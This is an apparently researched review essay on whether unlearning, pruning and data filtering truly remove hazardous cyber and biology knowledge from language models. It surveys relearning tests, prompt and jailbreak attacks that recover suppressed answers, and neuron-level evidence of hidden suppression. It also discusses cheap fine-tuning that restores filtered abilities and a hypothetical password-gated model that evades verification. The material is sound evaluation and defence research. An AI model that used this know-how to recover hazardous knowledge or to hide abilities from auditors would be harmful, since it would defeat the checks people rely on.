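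The held-out-facts test from the first section, which Deeb and Roger (2024) designed in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, largely avoids the problem. Suppose a developer makes a model unlearn the years of five unrelated events, say the opening of a bridge, a shipwreck, a treaty, an election and the founding of a football club, and the model now gets all five wrong. A tester fine-tunes the model on the correct years of the first four and then asks when the football club was founded. That year can't be inferred from the other four, so a correct answer suggests that it was still in the weights.

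One right answer could be luck, so the experiment used 785 facts for each dataset, with 628 for fine-tuning and 157 held out. The measure is

recovery rate = (held-out accuracy of the unlearned model after fine-tuning) / (held-out accuracy of the original model after the same fine-tuning)

If the original model gets 80% of the held-out questions right and the unlearned model gets 72% right after fine-tuning, the recovery rate is 90%, regardless of the unlearned model's accuracy before fine-tuning.

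Deeb and Roger tested Llama 3 8B on the dates of twentieth-century events, on MMLU subjects with little overlap, and on a trimmed version of WMDP. They unlearned each set with RMU, with gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on a retain set, or by training on false answers. To keep the comparison realistic, they chose settings that lowered the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. The fine-tuning recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy for every method. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, Roger's essay on the experiment, adds that no technique came close to halving held-out accuracy after retraining, even at strengths that began to severely damage the model.

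The 88% recovery rate slightly overstates how much knowledge was recovered, because a model that knows nothing still gets a quarter of four-choice questions right. If the original accuracy was 80%, recovering 88% of it gives 70.4%, which is still about 83% of the original margin over guessing.

This is much stronger evidence than a low score on the forgotten questions. A model can score low because it has lost the facts, refuses to answer, has scrambled activations or has learned to prefer wrong answers. Only the first should persist after fine-tuning on other facts from the same set. A high score after this fine-tuning shows that the information was still there, but a low score might only mean that the tester fine-tuned badly. Deeb and Roger therefore define successful unlearning as withstanding the best attack that anyone can find, and fine-tuning is just the one they tried.

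They also give an exact definition of the goal. Take a fact that nobody could work out from general knowledge, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If history had gone the other way and the training texts had said 1949, the weights after perfect unlearning should look no different, apart from the usual randomness of training. Write Y for the answer, θ for the trained weights and U for the unlearning process. The information is gone if and only if

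I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity tells you about another. Nobody can calculate this for a real model, but accuracy on the held-out facts gives a rough idea of it.

Two further experiments show that the test can give either result. In the first, Deeb and Roger taught the model invented birthdays through one set of layers, then applied unlearning only to other layers, so the facts were certain to survive. Fine-tuning recovered them. In the second, they applied ordinary unlearning to invented birthdays, and fine-tuning recovered nothing, which suggests that unlearning had removed the facts. The first version of the paper reported the opposite for this second experiment because the list of birthdays contained duplicate names with different dates. A reviewer's comment led to the correction.

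The model had learned the birthdays in a short extra round of training and the historical dates during its main training. The corrected result therefore suggests that facts added at the end may be easier to remove, so a test on such facts could make an unlearning method look better than it is. The essay presents this cautiously because it happened with only one dataset.

The test is also designed to test knowledge of facts. Deeb and Roger had to remove WMDP questions that tested skills or relied on the same information as other questions. Replication is a skill, and learning to install one program plausibly helps a model install the next, so progress on a held-out step wouldn't prove that the model already knew how to do it. A tester would need a reference model, as in Marosi and Antal's chess comparison.

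### Recovery by prompting alone

Most users of a commercial model can't fine-tune it, because they lack access to its weights or to a fine-tuning service. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft reported in August, examined how much people could recover just by phrasing their requests differently. Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026) brought the study to a wider audience on 30 November.

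The study used TOFU, a benchmark with 20 questions about each of 200 invented authors. The researchers trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on all 200 and applied six unlearning methods to it. Two of the methods only add something to the prompt, and they did badly even on plain questions when there were more authors to forget. The researchers therefore attacked only the four that change the weights: NPO, a simpler variant called SimNPO, RMU, and AltPO, which also trains the model to give plausible alternative answers.

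For the attacks, the developer had to remove two of the 200 authors, or 40 questions. The usual measure, Forget Quality, compares the model's behaviour on the forgotten questions with that of a model trained without those authors. The four methods scored between 0.765 and 0.999, where 1 is best, so by this measure they had mostly succeeded. A second language model then wrote and revised eight kinds of prompts to extract the answers, and a third judged how much of the correct answer each reply revealed. Attacks succeeded in 72.8% of cases for NPO, 74.7% for SimNPO, 75.3% for AltPO and 84.3% for RMU, compared with 87.5% for the unprotected model.

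Rewording the question was the least effective approach, at about 70% on average. Prompts that claimed special authority or posed as system instructions were the most effective, at about 87%. Multiple-choice versions did worst, at only 45% to 50% for three of the methods. This somewhat weakens the case for using WMDP, which is multiple-choice, to measure what an attacker could get out of a model.

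These figures probably overstate how much information survived. The paper's main example of a recovery is the birthplace of an invented author, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, which the model correctly gave as Kuwait City. A model that had never heard of him might well guess the same from his name. The scoring was also lenient. Any score above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 counted as a leak, and the judge gave 0.739 to a reply that made the author's parents an architect and a journalist when they were supposed to be a florist and a game developer. A person who checked ten replies agreed with the judge on seven.

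Gupta and colleagues defend the judge by noting that its scores correlate strongly (0.924) with word overlap with the correct answer. This offers limited reassurance, because the reply about the architect also shares most of its words with the correct answer. Interpreting the result requires the attack rate on a model that was never trained on the two authors. A rate of 20% would mean the attacks had recovered a great deal, while 70% would mean they had recovered very little. The paper compares the attacked models only with the unprotected one.

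On the other hand, the facts about the invented authors were added by late fine-tuning, like the birthdays in Deeb and Roger's corrected experiment. If unlearning works better on such facts, the same methods would do worse on knowledge from a model's main training. It is hard to say which error is larger. The study does show that a model can score 0.999 on Forget Quality and still give the right answer when asked differently, which alone is a good reason not to rely on the measure.

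The researchers also asked the 40 questions in seven other languages, without any tricks, and 2.95% of the replies counted as leaks. They scored these replies by word overlap instead of using the judge, and they note that this makes the two rates incomparable. Arabic, Hindi and Japanese produced no leaks, but that could be an artefact if the correct answers used for comparison stayed in English.

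### Newer methods under attack

Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya tested some of the newer methods on hazardous knowledge from a model's main training. Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, extended WMDP in two ways. They subjected unlearned models to several kinds of jailbreak and recorded the highest score that any of them achieved. They also wrote 100 safe questions for each field that lie close to the hazardous ones, to see what else a method destroys. Besides RMU, NPO and SimNPO, they tested ELM (Erasure of Language Memory) and OrthoGrad, a method from 2025. For biology on Llama 3 8B, the scores in percent were:

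| Method | Hazardous questions, asked directly | Hazardous questions, best jailbreak | MMLU | Safe neighbouring questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.1 | – | 60.1 | 100 |
| RMU | 25.0 | 28.1 | 40.2 | 26 |
| ELM | 33.2 | 49.1 | 53.9 | 48 |
| NPO | 29.5 | 54.2 | 49.0 | 36 |
| SimNPO | 26.1 | 60.1 | 37.1 | 29 |
| OrthoGrad | 27.4 | 62.5 | 53.8 | 38 |

RMU was by far the most robust method here, probably because it also removed knowledge that wasn't hazardous. The model did as badly on safe biology (last column) as on hazardous biology, and it lost a third of its MMLU score. A developer can always make knowledge hard to recover by destroying everything around it. ELM preserved more, but nearly half of the hazardous answers could be recovered. OrthoGrad looked almost as good as RMU on direct questions, but recovery brought its score most of the way back to the original. The exact figures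 in the last column are somewhat uncertain because a language model wrote the safe questions and a human expert checked only the cyber ones, though drops of 50 points or more are too large to blame on a few bad questions.

Results for the same method also vary a lot between studies. On Zephyr-7B with RMU, Diamant and colleagues' best jailbreak raised the score to only 36.4%, although they used an attack based on one that Łucki and colleagues had used to reach 53.9%. The two groups may have run RMU with different settings, or one may have tuned the attack better. Either way, one group's failure to break a method is weak evidence that the method is hard to break.

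None of these jailbreaks changes the weights, so they don't test whether ELM or OrthoGrad resists relearning. Earlier methods that were claimed to resist it have a poor record. RepNoise and TAR, both from 2024, were designed to make harmful fine-tuning fail. Łucki and colleagues say TAR stops some fine-tuning attacks but has no effect on others. A comment under Roger's essay reports that RepNoise fails once the attacker chooses a suitable learning rate (the size of each training step), and that TAR fails against LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that needs less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights. Deeb and Roger tried and failed to reproduce another method, which its developers had called somewhat robust to fine-tuning.

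*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) made unlearned knowledge harder to recover by training a fresh network on the outputs of the unlearned one. Filtering the training data goes further, since the dangerous material then never enters the weights. Other researchers have started to look for leftover knowledge inside the networks, and one study inspected the neurons of 23 unlearned models.

Any method that did make fine-tuning hard would also make deletion harder to verify. The same comment under the essay describes a hypothetical model that has "forgotten" hazardous facts on every prompt except those containing a secret password, and that also resists fine-tuning. The facts would still be in its weights, but Deeb and Roger's test would not detect them, because it relies on fine-tuning to bring them out. A model's failure to relearn facts is therefore weaker evidence that they are gone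 the more the unlearning method makes it resist relearning.

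## What neurons show about unlearned and pruned networks

Fine-tuning can't expose knowledge in a model that resists fine-tuning, but looking inside the network might, since that needs no retraining. Two posts from Anthropic's Fellows programme in November 2026 argue that individual neurons are easier to interpret than researchers had thought. For several years, researchers saw little hope of studying a network one neuron at a time, because most neurons respond to many unrelated inputs.

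### What a neuron adds

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what each neuron does to the model's output as well as at what makes it fire. A language model keeps a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. For a layer with n neurons, the neurons' addition is

a₁·w₁ + a₂·w₂ + … + aₙ·wₙ

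where a is a neuron's activation (how strongly it fires on this text) and w is a list of numbers that is the same for every text. Because w never changes, a researcher can translate it into words once. For this Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens, a tool that links a neuron's addition to the words it makes more likely.

One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires on questions about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on questions about the author of the fourth Gospel. It adds "John" in both cases, though the inputs look unrelated. In the cases the researchers sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

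That makes neurons easier to read, but it doesn't make facts easier to delete. Switching off the John neuron to remove some hacking knowledge would also affect an answer about the Bible. Facts are also spread across many neurons. According to the fullest press account, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), 15 of the 18 facts tested each required removing between 44 and 273 neurons. When the researchers intervened on the neurons the model uses to recall that García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, it named Borges, another famous Latin American writer. A model can therefore give a plausible wrong answer after a deletion, rather than no answer.

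### Twenty-three unlearned models

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, applied this approach to 23 public models that other researchers had unlearned on the cyber security part of WMDP. On the usual test, where the model picks a letter, some of them scored little better than guessing.

The researchers then removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of the four answers. For example, a question might ask which port secure websites normally use, with 443 as answer C. An unlearned model may give all four letters the same probability, so it scores no better than guessing, but still give "443" a higher probability than any of the wrong numbers. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct text still ranked first on most of the questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning.

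How a model ranks answers doesn't by itself prove that the knowledge survived. A model never trained on cyber security would rank the right answer first about a quarter of the time by chance, and more often if the right answers read more naturally than the wrong ones. Evidence from inside the networks is less open to this objection.

Unlearning had lowered the scores in two main ways. The methods that did best on the usual test had created something like a backdoor triggered by cybersecurity text. Infobae, an Argentine news site, reports that certain neurons fired 20 to 100 times more strongly on such text than before unlearning, but still fired weakly on other text. Their output added noise that disrupted how the model calculated its answer. RMU, which pushes activations on hazardous topics towards a random target, is designed to have much the same effect.

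With gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR, the answer instead seems to take shape in the middle layers before the last layers suppress it. 凤凰网 reports that neurons that had been active on all kinds of text now fired 3 to 50 times more strongly, or hundreds of times more strongly with TAR. That would explain why these methods also damaged the models' handling of text unrelated to hacking.

Shone and Dunlap then returned some neurons to their earlier state. In some of the models, restoring only a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons moved some of the suppressed answers back to first place. Restoring randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect, so the recovery depended on which neurons were restored.

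A few dozen neurons could hardly hold the answers to many different questions, so putting the old neurons back probably did not simply put the old knowledge back. Another experiment largely avoids this concern because it restored no neurons. On cyber security questions, the unlearning methods K-FADE and CUT shifted the models' activations in one consistent direction. When the researchers removed just that direction, the models ranked the correct answer first on 72–84% of questions, up from 32–47%. Łucki and colleagues had found a similar effect for RMU, an older method.

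The K-FADE and CUT figures also suggest that 14 is an undercount. The correct answer came first on only 32% to 47% of questions, so models like these would not have been among the 14, yet most of their knowledge came back.

The best-scoring methods may build a backdoor because the forget set can't contain every fact that the benchmark asks about. To lower the score on the missing facts, training has to produce something that works on any text about cyber security, such as noise triggered by the topic. Shone and Dunlap suspect that a trained model may be unable to forget cyber knowledge that was left out of the forget set. A method that really removed only the listed facts might therefore do worse on today's tests than one that hides the whole subject. If so, ranking methods by their WMDP scores wrongly favors hiding knowledge over removing it.

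The study covers one set of public models and none of Anthropic's commercial ones. Inc. Russia points out that it doesn't prove complete removal is impossible. The study also didn't test whether any of the 14 models could help someone carry out an attack, which takes far more than recognising the right answer among four.

### Reading a network and intervening in it

Other work supports the picture of late suppression. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) treats it mathematically. Write S for the sensitive content (say, the correct answer to a question), H for the activations inside the model and Y for its output. The model calculates Y from H, so Y can't carry more information about S than H does:

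I(S; Y) ≤ I(S; H)

Training can bring the left side close to zero just by making the decoder, the part that turns activations into words, insensitive to S. The right side depends on the rest of the network, and the paper derives a lower bound above zero that holds whatever the decoder does.

How much this matters depends on whether real unlearning leaves the earlier layers largely unchanged. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compared a model's activations on the same text before and after unlearning, layer by layer, in five languages. The two sets of activations pointed in nearly the same direction through the first two-thirds of the layers, though slightly less so for Chinese, and then diverged sharply. The paper concludes that the knowledge stays largely intact in the earlier layers. The measurement doesn't fully support this, because activations can point in almost the same direction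 and still differ in the small component that carries one fact.

*Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* tested whether six unlearning methods hide knowledge in biology models behind an ordinary learned refusal. Only one model, made with a variant of RMU, had a clean refusal direction, and cancelling that direction cut refusals from 98% to zero. The other methods don't seem to work by teaching the model to refuse.

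Some evidence points the other way. In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) tested eight methods in three model families. They examined the models' answers, the raw scores behind those answers, and the activations, which they read with probes (small classifiers trained to pick out information). They judged RMU and TAR robust, but the knowledge that ELM was meant to remove was easy to recover. Putting Hindi filler text before the question brought accuracy to 57.3%.

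This is hard to reconcile with Shone and Dunlap, who found that TAR models compute the answer and then suppress it, or with the finding that cancelling a direction recovers an RMU model's biology knowledge. The results probably differ because Jang and colleagues mostly read the network, whereas the other experiments intervened in it. If noise has scrambled the activations, a probe may find nothing useful in them, but removing the noise lets the later layers work again. In *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, for example, the unlearned model answered a question about processors with incoherent text, but gave a coherent answer after the intervention. That answer still differed from the original model's, so RMU may have done more than add noise.

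Finding a capability inside a network is therefore much stronger evidence than failing to find it. This is a problem for verification, because a developer who wants to certify a removal has to rely on the weaker evidence.

### Certifying an absence

An internal check can come close to confirming deletion when the target is narrow. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) removed backdoors from ResNet-18, a small image-recognition network, and then measured how much backdoor-related activity remained. Its method left the network closer to a clean one than rival defences did, which the paper presents as evidence of complete removal. But a backdoor is one behaviour with one trigger, and the researchers had a clean network for comparison. A developer trying to delete an ability such as replication has no trigger to look for and usually no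 clean model.

Without a clean model, internal scores are harder to trust. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) proposes activation-based scores for detecting suppressed knowledge. In its results for Qwen2.5-7B, gradient ascent and DPO both nearly eliminated one concept from the model's answers. The jailbreak search GCG then had a success rate of 0.8 against the DPO model and zero against the gradient ascent model. Yet one of the paper's scores, where lower is better, was worse for gradient ascent (0.797) than for DPO (0.646). Gradient ascent may have left knowledge that GCG couldn't reach, or the score may measure something other than remaining knowledge.

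Shone and Dunlap's second post includes a more encouraging test. An AI auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, had to work out what hidden behaviour, if any, someone had trained into a model. Of the 68 modified models, 58 had a hidden behaviour. With access only to the models' outputs, the auditor was right in 40% of its attempts. This rose to 61% when it could also amplify the main direction of the training change, and to 75% when it had neuron readings as well.

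One model talked about Israeli food only when the year was 2027. None of the audit prompts mentioned that year, so the behaviour never appeared, but the auditor with neuron readings identified it in all three attempts. Ordinary testing tends to miss this kind of behaviour, as it does with the model that recalls dangerous facts only after a password. The auditors could compare each model with its state before the change, which an outsider often can't do, and a quarter of the attempts still failed. The grader was also Claude Opus 5.5, though it was given the true answers.

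Researchers disagree about how fully neurons can be interpreted. Nick Cammarata of the start-up Goodfire estimates that about 70% of the neurons in a random sample of 500 from GPT-2 XL, an old model, have one main meaning. In 2023 he could interpret only 1.7% of the model's neurons. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replies, in Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, that understanding part of what a neuron does can't easily guarantee a complete picture, because the neuron may play another role in combination with others. A partial picture is often enough to find hidden knowledge, but proving that the knowledge is absent requires a complete one.

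### Setting parts of a network to zero

The unlearning methods above all work by further training. A developer can also remove part of a network by setting its weights or activations to zero. Researchers usually call this ablation when they do it to learn what the part does, and pruning when they mean it to be permanent.

To choose which part of a network to examine, researchers commonly run the network on texts with and without the target concept and compare the activations. A neuron that averages 4.0 on texts about place names and 0.2 on other texts is a good candidate. The comparison shows only a correlation, so researchers then change the neuron's activation and see whether the output changes. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* used this two-step procedure to find the neurons responsible for a model's safe behaviour, which were about 5% of the total. For attention heads, which carry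 information from earlier tokens to later ones, researchers often switch off one head at a time and measure how far the score of the right answer falls.

Sparse autoencoders offer a finer choice of what to edit. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. In an early attempt on two small Gemma models from Google, researchers found that setting biology-related features to zero didn't work. To make the model fail some of the WMDP biology questions, they had to push the features to negative values, which is closer to suppressing the knowledge than to deleting it. Changing several features at once could unlearn several topics, but with side effects at least as large as RMU's.

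*Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) reports much better results. Its method, ARIA, uses features to detect the forbidden topic while the model is running. Accuracy on WMDP's cyber questions was at most 0.25%, even when the model was sampled 64 times per question, attacked with prompts or fine-tuned further. That is far below random guessing, which suggests that the system is blocking answers regardless of what the weights still contain. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model without such a filter. The detector had also partly learned to detect a writing style in the training data that had little to do with cyber security, so a feature may not represent what its label suggests.

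The side effects come largely from parts of the network that several abilities share. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, try to avoid changing those parts. They find the directions that are common across many texts and remove them from each training update before applying it, so the update should affect only what is specific to the unwanted fact. They report more robust removal with little disruption.

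### Compensation without training

Removing the part of a network that performs a task may have little effect on how well the network does that task. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They found a few attention heads that copy the name Mary to the end. When they switched those heads off, the model's preference for Mary over John fell by only about 5%, because other heads that had contributed little before took over the copying.

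In "The Hydra Effect" (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues named this after the monster that grew new heads. They switched off whole attention layers in a language model with 7 billion weights while it recalled facts, and found that another layer often compensated. If a layer adds 4 points to the right answer's score, but switching it off lowers the score by only 1, later layers have made up the other 3. Some of the compensation came from late layers that normally lower the leading answer's score and now lowered it less. The layers compensated even though the model was trained without randomly switching parts off, a common technique that would encourage redundancy.

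The compensation is usually incomplete. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) switched off single attention heads in models of several families and sizes running on ordinary text. The models rarely restored the lost contribution in full, and the amount restored varied a lot between prompts, sometimes exceeding the original. Up to 30% of the lost contribution came back because a model rescales its list of numbers to a standard size before producing its output, so removing one contribution makes all the others count for more.

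Developers should test the whole model after each cut. Deleting the few parts with the largest measured effects may not remove the ability, and a part with a small effect may still contribute to it, since other parts may have compensated for its loss. Consistent with this, Shone and Dunlap found that dislodging a typical fact takes the removal of dozens or hundreds of neurons, and that the probability of the right answer declined gradually as they removed more of the relevant ones.

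### Regrowth through training

Pruning usually damages a model, so developers retrain it briefly, which can bring the deleted concept back. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, took small language models trained to label names in text and pruned the neurons most associated with a concept such as place names. After brief retraining, the models performed well again. The concept had moved, partly to neurons that already handled similar meanings, and more advanced concepts had shifted to earlier layers. Checking only the pruned neurons would have missed this.

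The retraining task still involved place names, so the models may partly have learned the concept again. Backdoors are a clearer case because clean data, which doesn't contain the trigger, can't teach the backdoor. *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities Based on Unlearning Weight Changes* reports that ordinary fine-tuning on clean data, meant to restore accuracy after pruning, brings the backdoor effect back, so some of the backdoor must have survived the pruning. The paper proposes zeroing the neurons whose weights change most when the network unlearns clean data, then constraining the fine-tuning so that the backdoor doesn't return.

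A model can also recover after retraining for reasons unrelated to the deleted knowledge. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrained many unlearned models under the same budget. Zephyr-7B unlearned with RMU regained 27.8 percentage points on the forgotten questions. With gradient ascent it regained 16.5 points, but its general accuracy also rose from 26.3% to 54.5%, because gradient ascent had badly damaged the whole model and retraining partly repaired it. A heavily pruned model could recover in the same way, so a tester needs to measure unrelated abilities alongside the deleted one before concluding that the deleted one has regrown.

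Compensation happens within a single pass through the network, as later layers respond to altered input, and regrowth happens because a person trains the model further. None of these models tried to recover a lost ability. Compensation occurs in models that only predict the next word, so the name "Hydra effect" is misleading in suggesting resistance. A system that deliberately got round a deletion would have to notice that it had lost the ability and then respond, such as by retraining itself or handing the work to another model.

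## Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Unlearning and pruning start with a model that has already learned the dangerous material, and much of what they suppress can be recovered. With data filtering, a developer instead removes the material before training begins. The finished model then has no dangerous knowledge to recover, except what the filter missed and what the model worked out from other texts. Anyone who has the weights can still teach the model the subject, so the value of filtering depends largely on how hard that is.

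### Filtering biology out of a language model

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on unfiltered text and some on filtered versions of it. The researchers were from the non-profit EleutherAI, UK AISI and the University of Oxford, and the work appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026.

Their filter has up to two stages. The first uses a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from papers in WMDP's biology forget set. Documents with two or more of these terms are flagged, and about 92% of documents pass. In the second stage, a small classifier estimates how likely each flagged document is to be hazardous. A leaflet about covering your cough might be flagged for mentioning pathogens, but the classifier should let it through.

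Training had a main stage of 500 billion tokens and a final stage of 50 billion tokens, with more high-quality and specialist text. One filtered model used the blocklist alone throughout. Another added the classifier in the final stage, which saved nearly half of the documents that the blocklist would have removed there. These were the results in percent:

| Filter | Documents removed, main / final stage | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, answers scored separately | MMLU |
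|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 / 0 | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 |
| Blocklist only | 8.4 / 9.4 | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 |
| Blocklist, plus classifier in the final stage | 8.4 / 5.0 | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 |

The hazardous questions come from WMDP, but O'Brien and colleagues first had to remove many that a model could answer without knowing any biology. For example, always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the full biology set. The multiple-choice column leaves out every question that three other models could guess from the options alone. For the next column, they showed the model one answer at a time and measured the probability it assigned to each.

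On that second measure, the filtered models scored about 25%, as expected from guessing. They did better at picking letters, perhaps because they had learned general tricks for multiple-choice tests. Shone and Dunlap saw the reverse in many unlearned models, which failed when they had to pick a letter but still gave the correct text the highest probability. Filtering hardly reduced general knowledge, although the blocklist alone lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points.

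### Trying to teach the missing biology

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the whole biology forget set twice, for a total of about 305 million tokens over 10,000 steps. The set includes papers that the benchmark's questions came from, so the models were trained directly on some of the tested material. Earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps. The filtered models learned slowly enough that O'Brien and colleagues describe them as resistant for the full run, and more than ten times as resistant as models protected after training.

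Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text is arguably a better test of whether a model has hidden knowledge. Fine-tuning on ten harmless texts had restored most of what RMU suppressed. Thousands of steps on encyclopedia text did not change the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology. The same training soon undid circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations on a forbidden topic much as RMU does.

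O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models falsehoods, by having Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the hazardous papers with errors and mixing the results into the final stage of training. This gave no convincing benefit over filtering, and often raised the filtered models' test scores. The researchers suspect that even wrong biology made the models more familiar with the field, which helped them exploit weaknesses in the tests.

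### Supplying the information in the prompt

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. To test this, the researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, again with Claude's help. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for anyone who had the abstract. The filtered models did well when they were given the abstract.

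Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model mostly stopped it from using the abstract. But no combination of defences held when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

How much this matters depends on who does the searching. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with a search tool could use it directly, so the model may add little. They also see a possible benefit for companies that keep their weights private, which could connect the model to a restricted library for trusted customers only. An agent that runs its own searches is a harder case, because it can find a missing fact and act on it without a person reading anything.

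### What Anthropic's 33% measures

In August 2025, the same month as the *Deep Ignorance* preprint, Anthropic published *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed texts about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data and reported that accuracy on harmful questions fell by 33%. This figure does not mean that the model gave a third fewer correct answers.

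Without filtering, the model answered 33.7% of the WMDP questions correctly. With filtering, it answered 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so Chen and colleagues compared only the margins above guessing:

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

Filtering lowered accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, which is 33% of the unfiltered model's margin over random guessing. If a model knows some answers and guesses the rest at random, these scores mean that the unfiltered model knew about 12 answers in 100 and the filtered model knew about 8. Subtracting the guesses is the right way to measure lost knowledge, but the unfiltered model had little knowledge to lose, so we can't infer much from this result about how filtering would affect a strong model.

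In a well-controlled comparison, Chen and colleagues trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, using the same number of documents for each. Filtering did not significantly lower scores for general knowledge, prose or code at the chosen setting.

To choose a filter, they tried six kinds of classifier and compared all of them, except a simple search for listed names, by F1 score. This combines precision (the share of flagged documents that really are hazardous) with recall (the share of hazardous documents that get flagged):

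F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a description of forbidden content, scored 0.96, while a much smaller model fine-tuned on labelled examples scored 0.94. The small model did the filtering because running Sonnet over the whole training set would have cost too much. Chen and colleagues did not determine how well the filtered model would resist fine-tuning or information in the prompt.

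### Protein models that never saw a virus

Researchers can apply the same idea to models trained on biological sequences instead of prose. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. By learning to fill in hidden letters, a protein language model also learns a good deal about which changes a protein can tolerate. Developers usually publish the weights of these models and have often relied on filtering to make the models safer.

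In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), including several researchers from UK AISI, trained protein language models in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights. Their filters ranged from removing only proteins from viruses that infect humans (0.11% of the training entries) to removing all viral proteins and their close relatives (4.8%).

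Leaving viral proteins out of the training data reduced performance mainly on viral proteins. One test compares a model's ranking of mutations by their effect with laboratory measurements, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. From the smallest models to the largest, agreement on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for unfiltered models and by 0.071 for models trained without viral proteins. On other proteins, the two gains were nearly equal. The gap on viral proteins therefore widened with size, mainly because the unfiltered models kept improving.

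The effect of filtering varied widely between viruses. In the largest model, filtering lowered agreement by 0.342 for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, but by only 0.018 for the influenza family. The unfiltered models predicted retroviruses best, so there was more ability for filtering to remove. Where a model would have predicted poorly anyway, filtering could make little difference.

Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing sequences until they matched the unfiltered ones. The most expensive case took 12 to 20 hours on a single H100, a high-end GPU, and cost 47 to 79 US dollars. Performance on non-viral proteins got slightly worse during the fine-tuning.

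The protein models were learning the ability from scratch, not recovering hidden knowledge. A relearning test uses a model that never saw the material as its reference, so good filtering counts as removal by definition. But the protein models show that nearly complete removal can still protect very little if teaching the ability from scratch costs less than $80.

Permitted data can also restore part of the capability that filtering removed. Fine-tuning the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins raised its agreement on viral proteins from 0.141 to 0.214. That closed 63% of its gap to the original unfiltered model, although an unfiltered model fine-tuned on the same data stayed well ahead.

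Evo 2, a model of DNA, gave similar results. Its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of its training data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports that a simple classifier using Evo 2's hidden layers could still predict the effects of mutations and the virulence of viruses about as well as one using a model trained without filtering. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes another experiment, in which fine-tuning on sequences from 110 harmful viruses partly restored the abilities that filtering was meant to remove.

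### Why one study found durability and the other did not

O'Brien and colleagues call filtering a state-of-the-art defence against tampering, while Maiwald and colleagues conclude that it isn't durable, but the amounts of computation needed to undo it in their studies are much closer than these conclusions suggest. By a common estimate of six arithmetic operations per weight per training token, one run of the attack on the language models took about 13 billion billion operations, compared with 14 to 24 billion billion for the recovery in the protein study that needed the most computation. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that the language-model attack costs about 50 dollars.

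Much of the disagreement is therefore about the standard of comparison. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with unlearning, which is far weaker, while Maiwald and colleagues asked what an attacker would have the resources to do. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps isn't a very large amount, since anyone able to run 100 could run thousands more. There is also some doubt about what the language-model attack achieved, because Maiwald and colleagues take 10,000 steps as the upper end of what recovery needs, whereas O'Brien and colleagues present it as how long the resistance lasted.

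The choice of test may matter even more. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained a language model with a billion weights after filtering out medical texts, then fine-tuned it on medical papers. After about 100,000 tokens of fine-tuning, roughly 3,000 times fewer than O'Brien and colleagues used, it predicted such papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. Adding RMU to the filtering raised the number of tokens needed only to 150,000.

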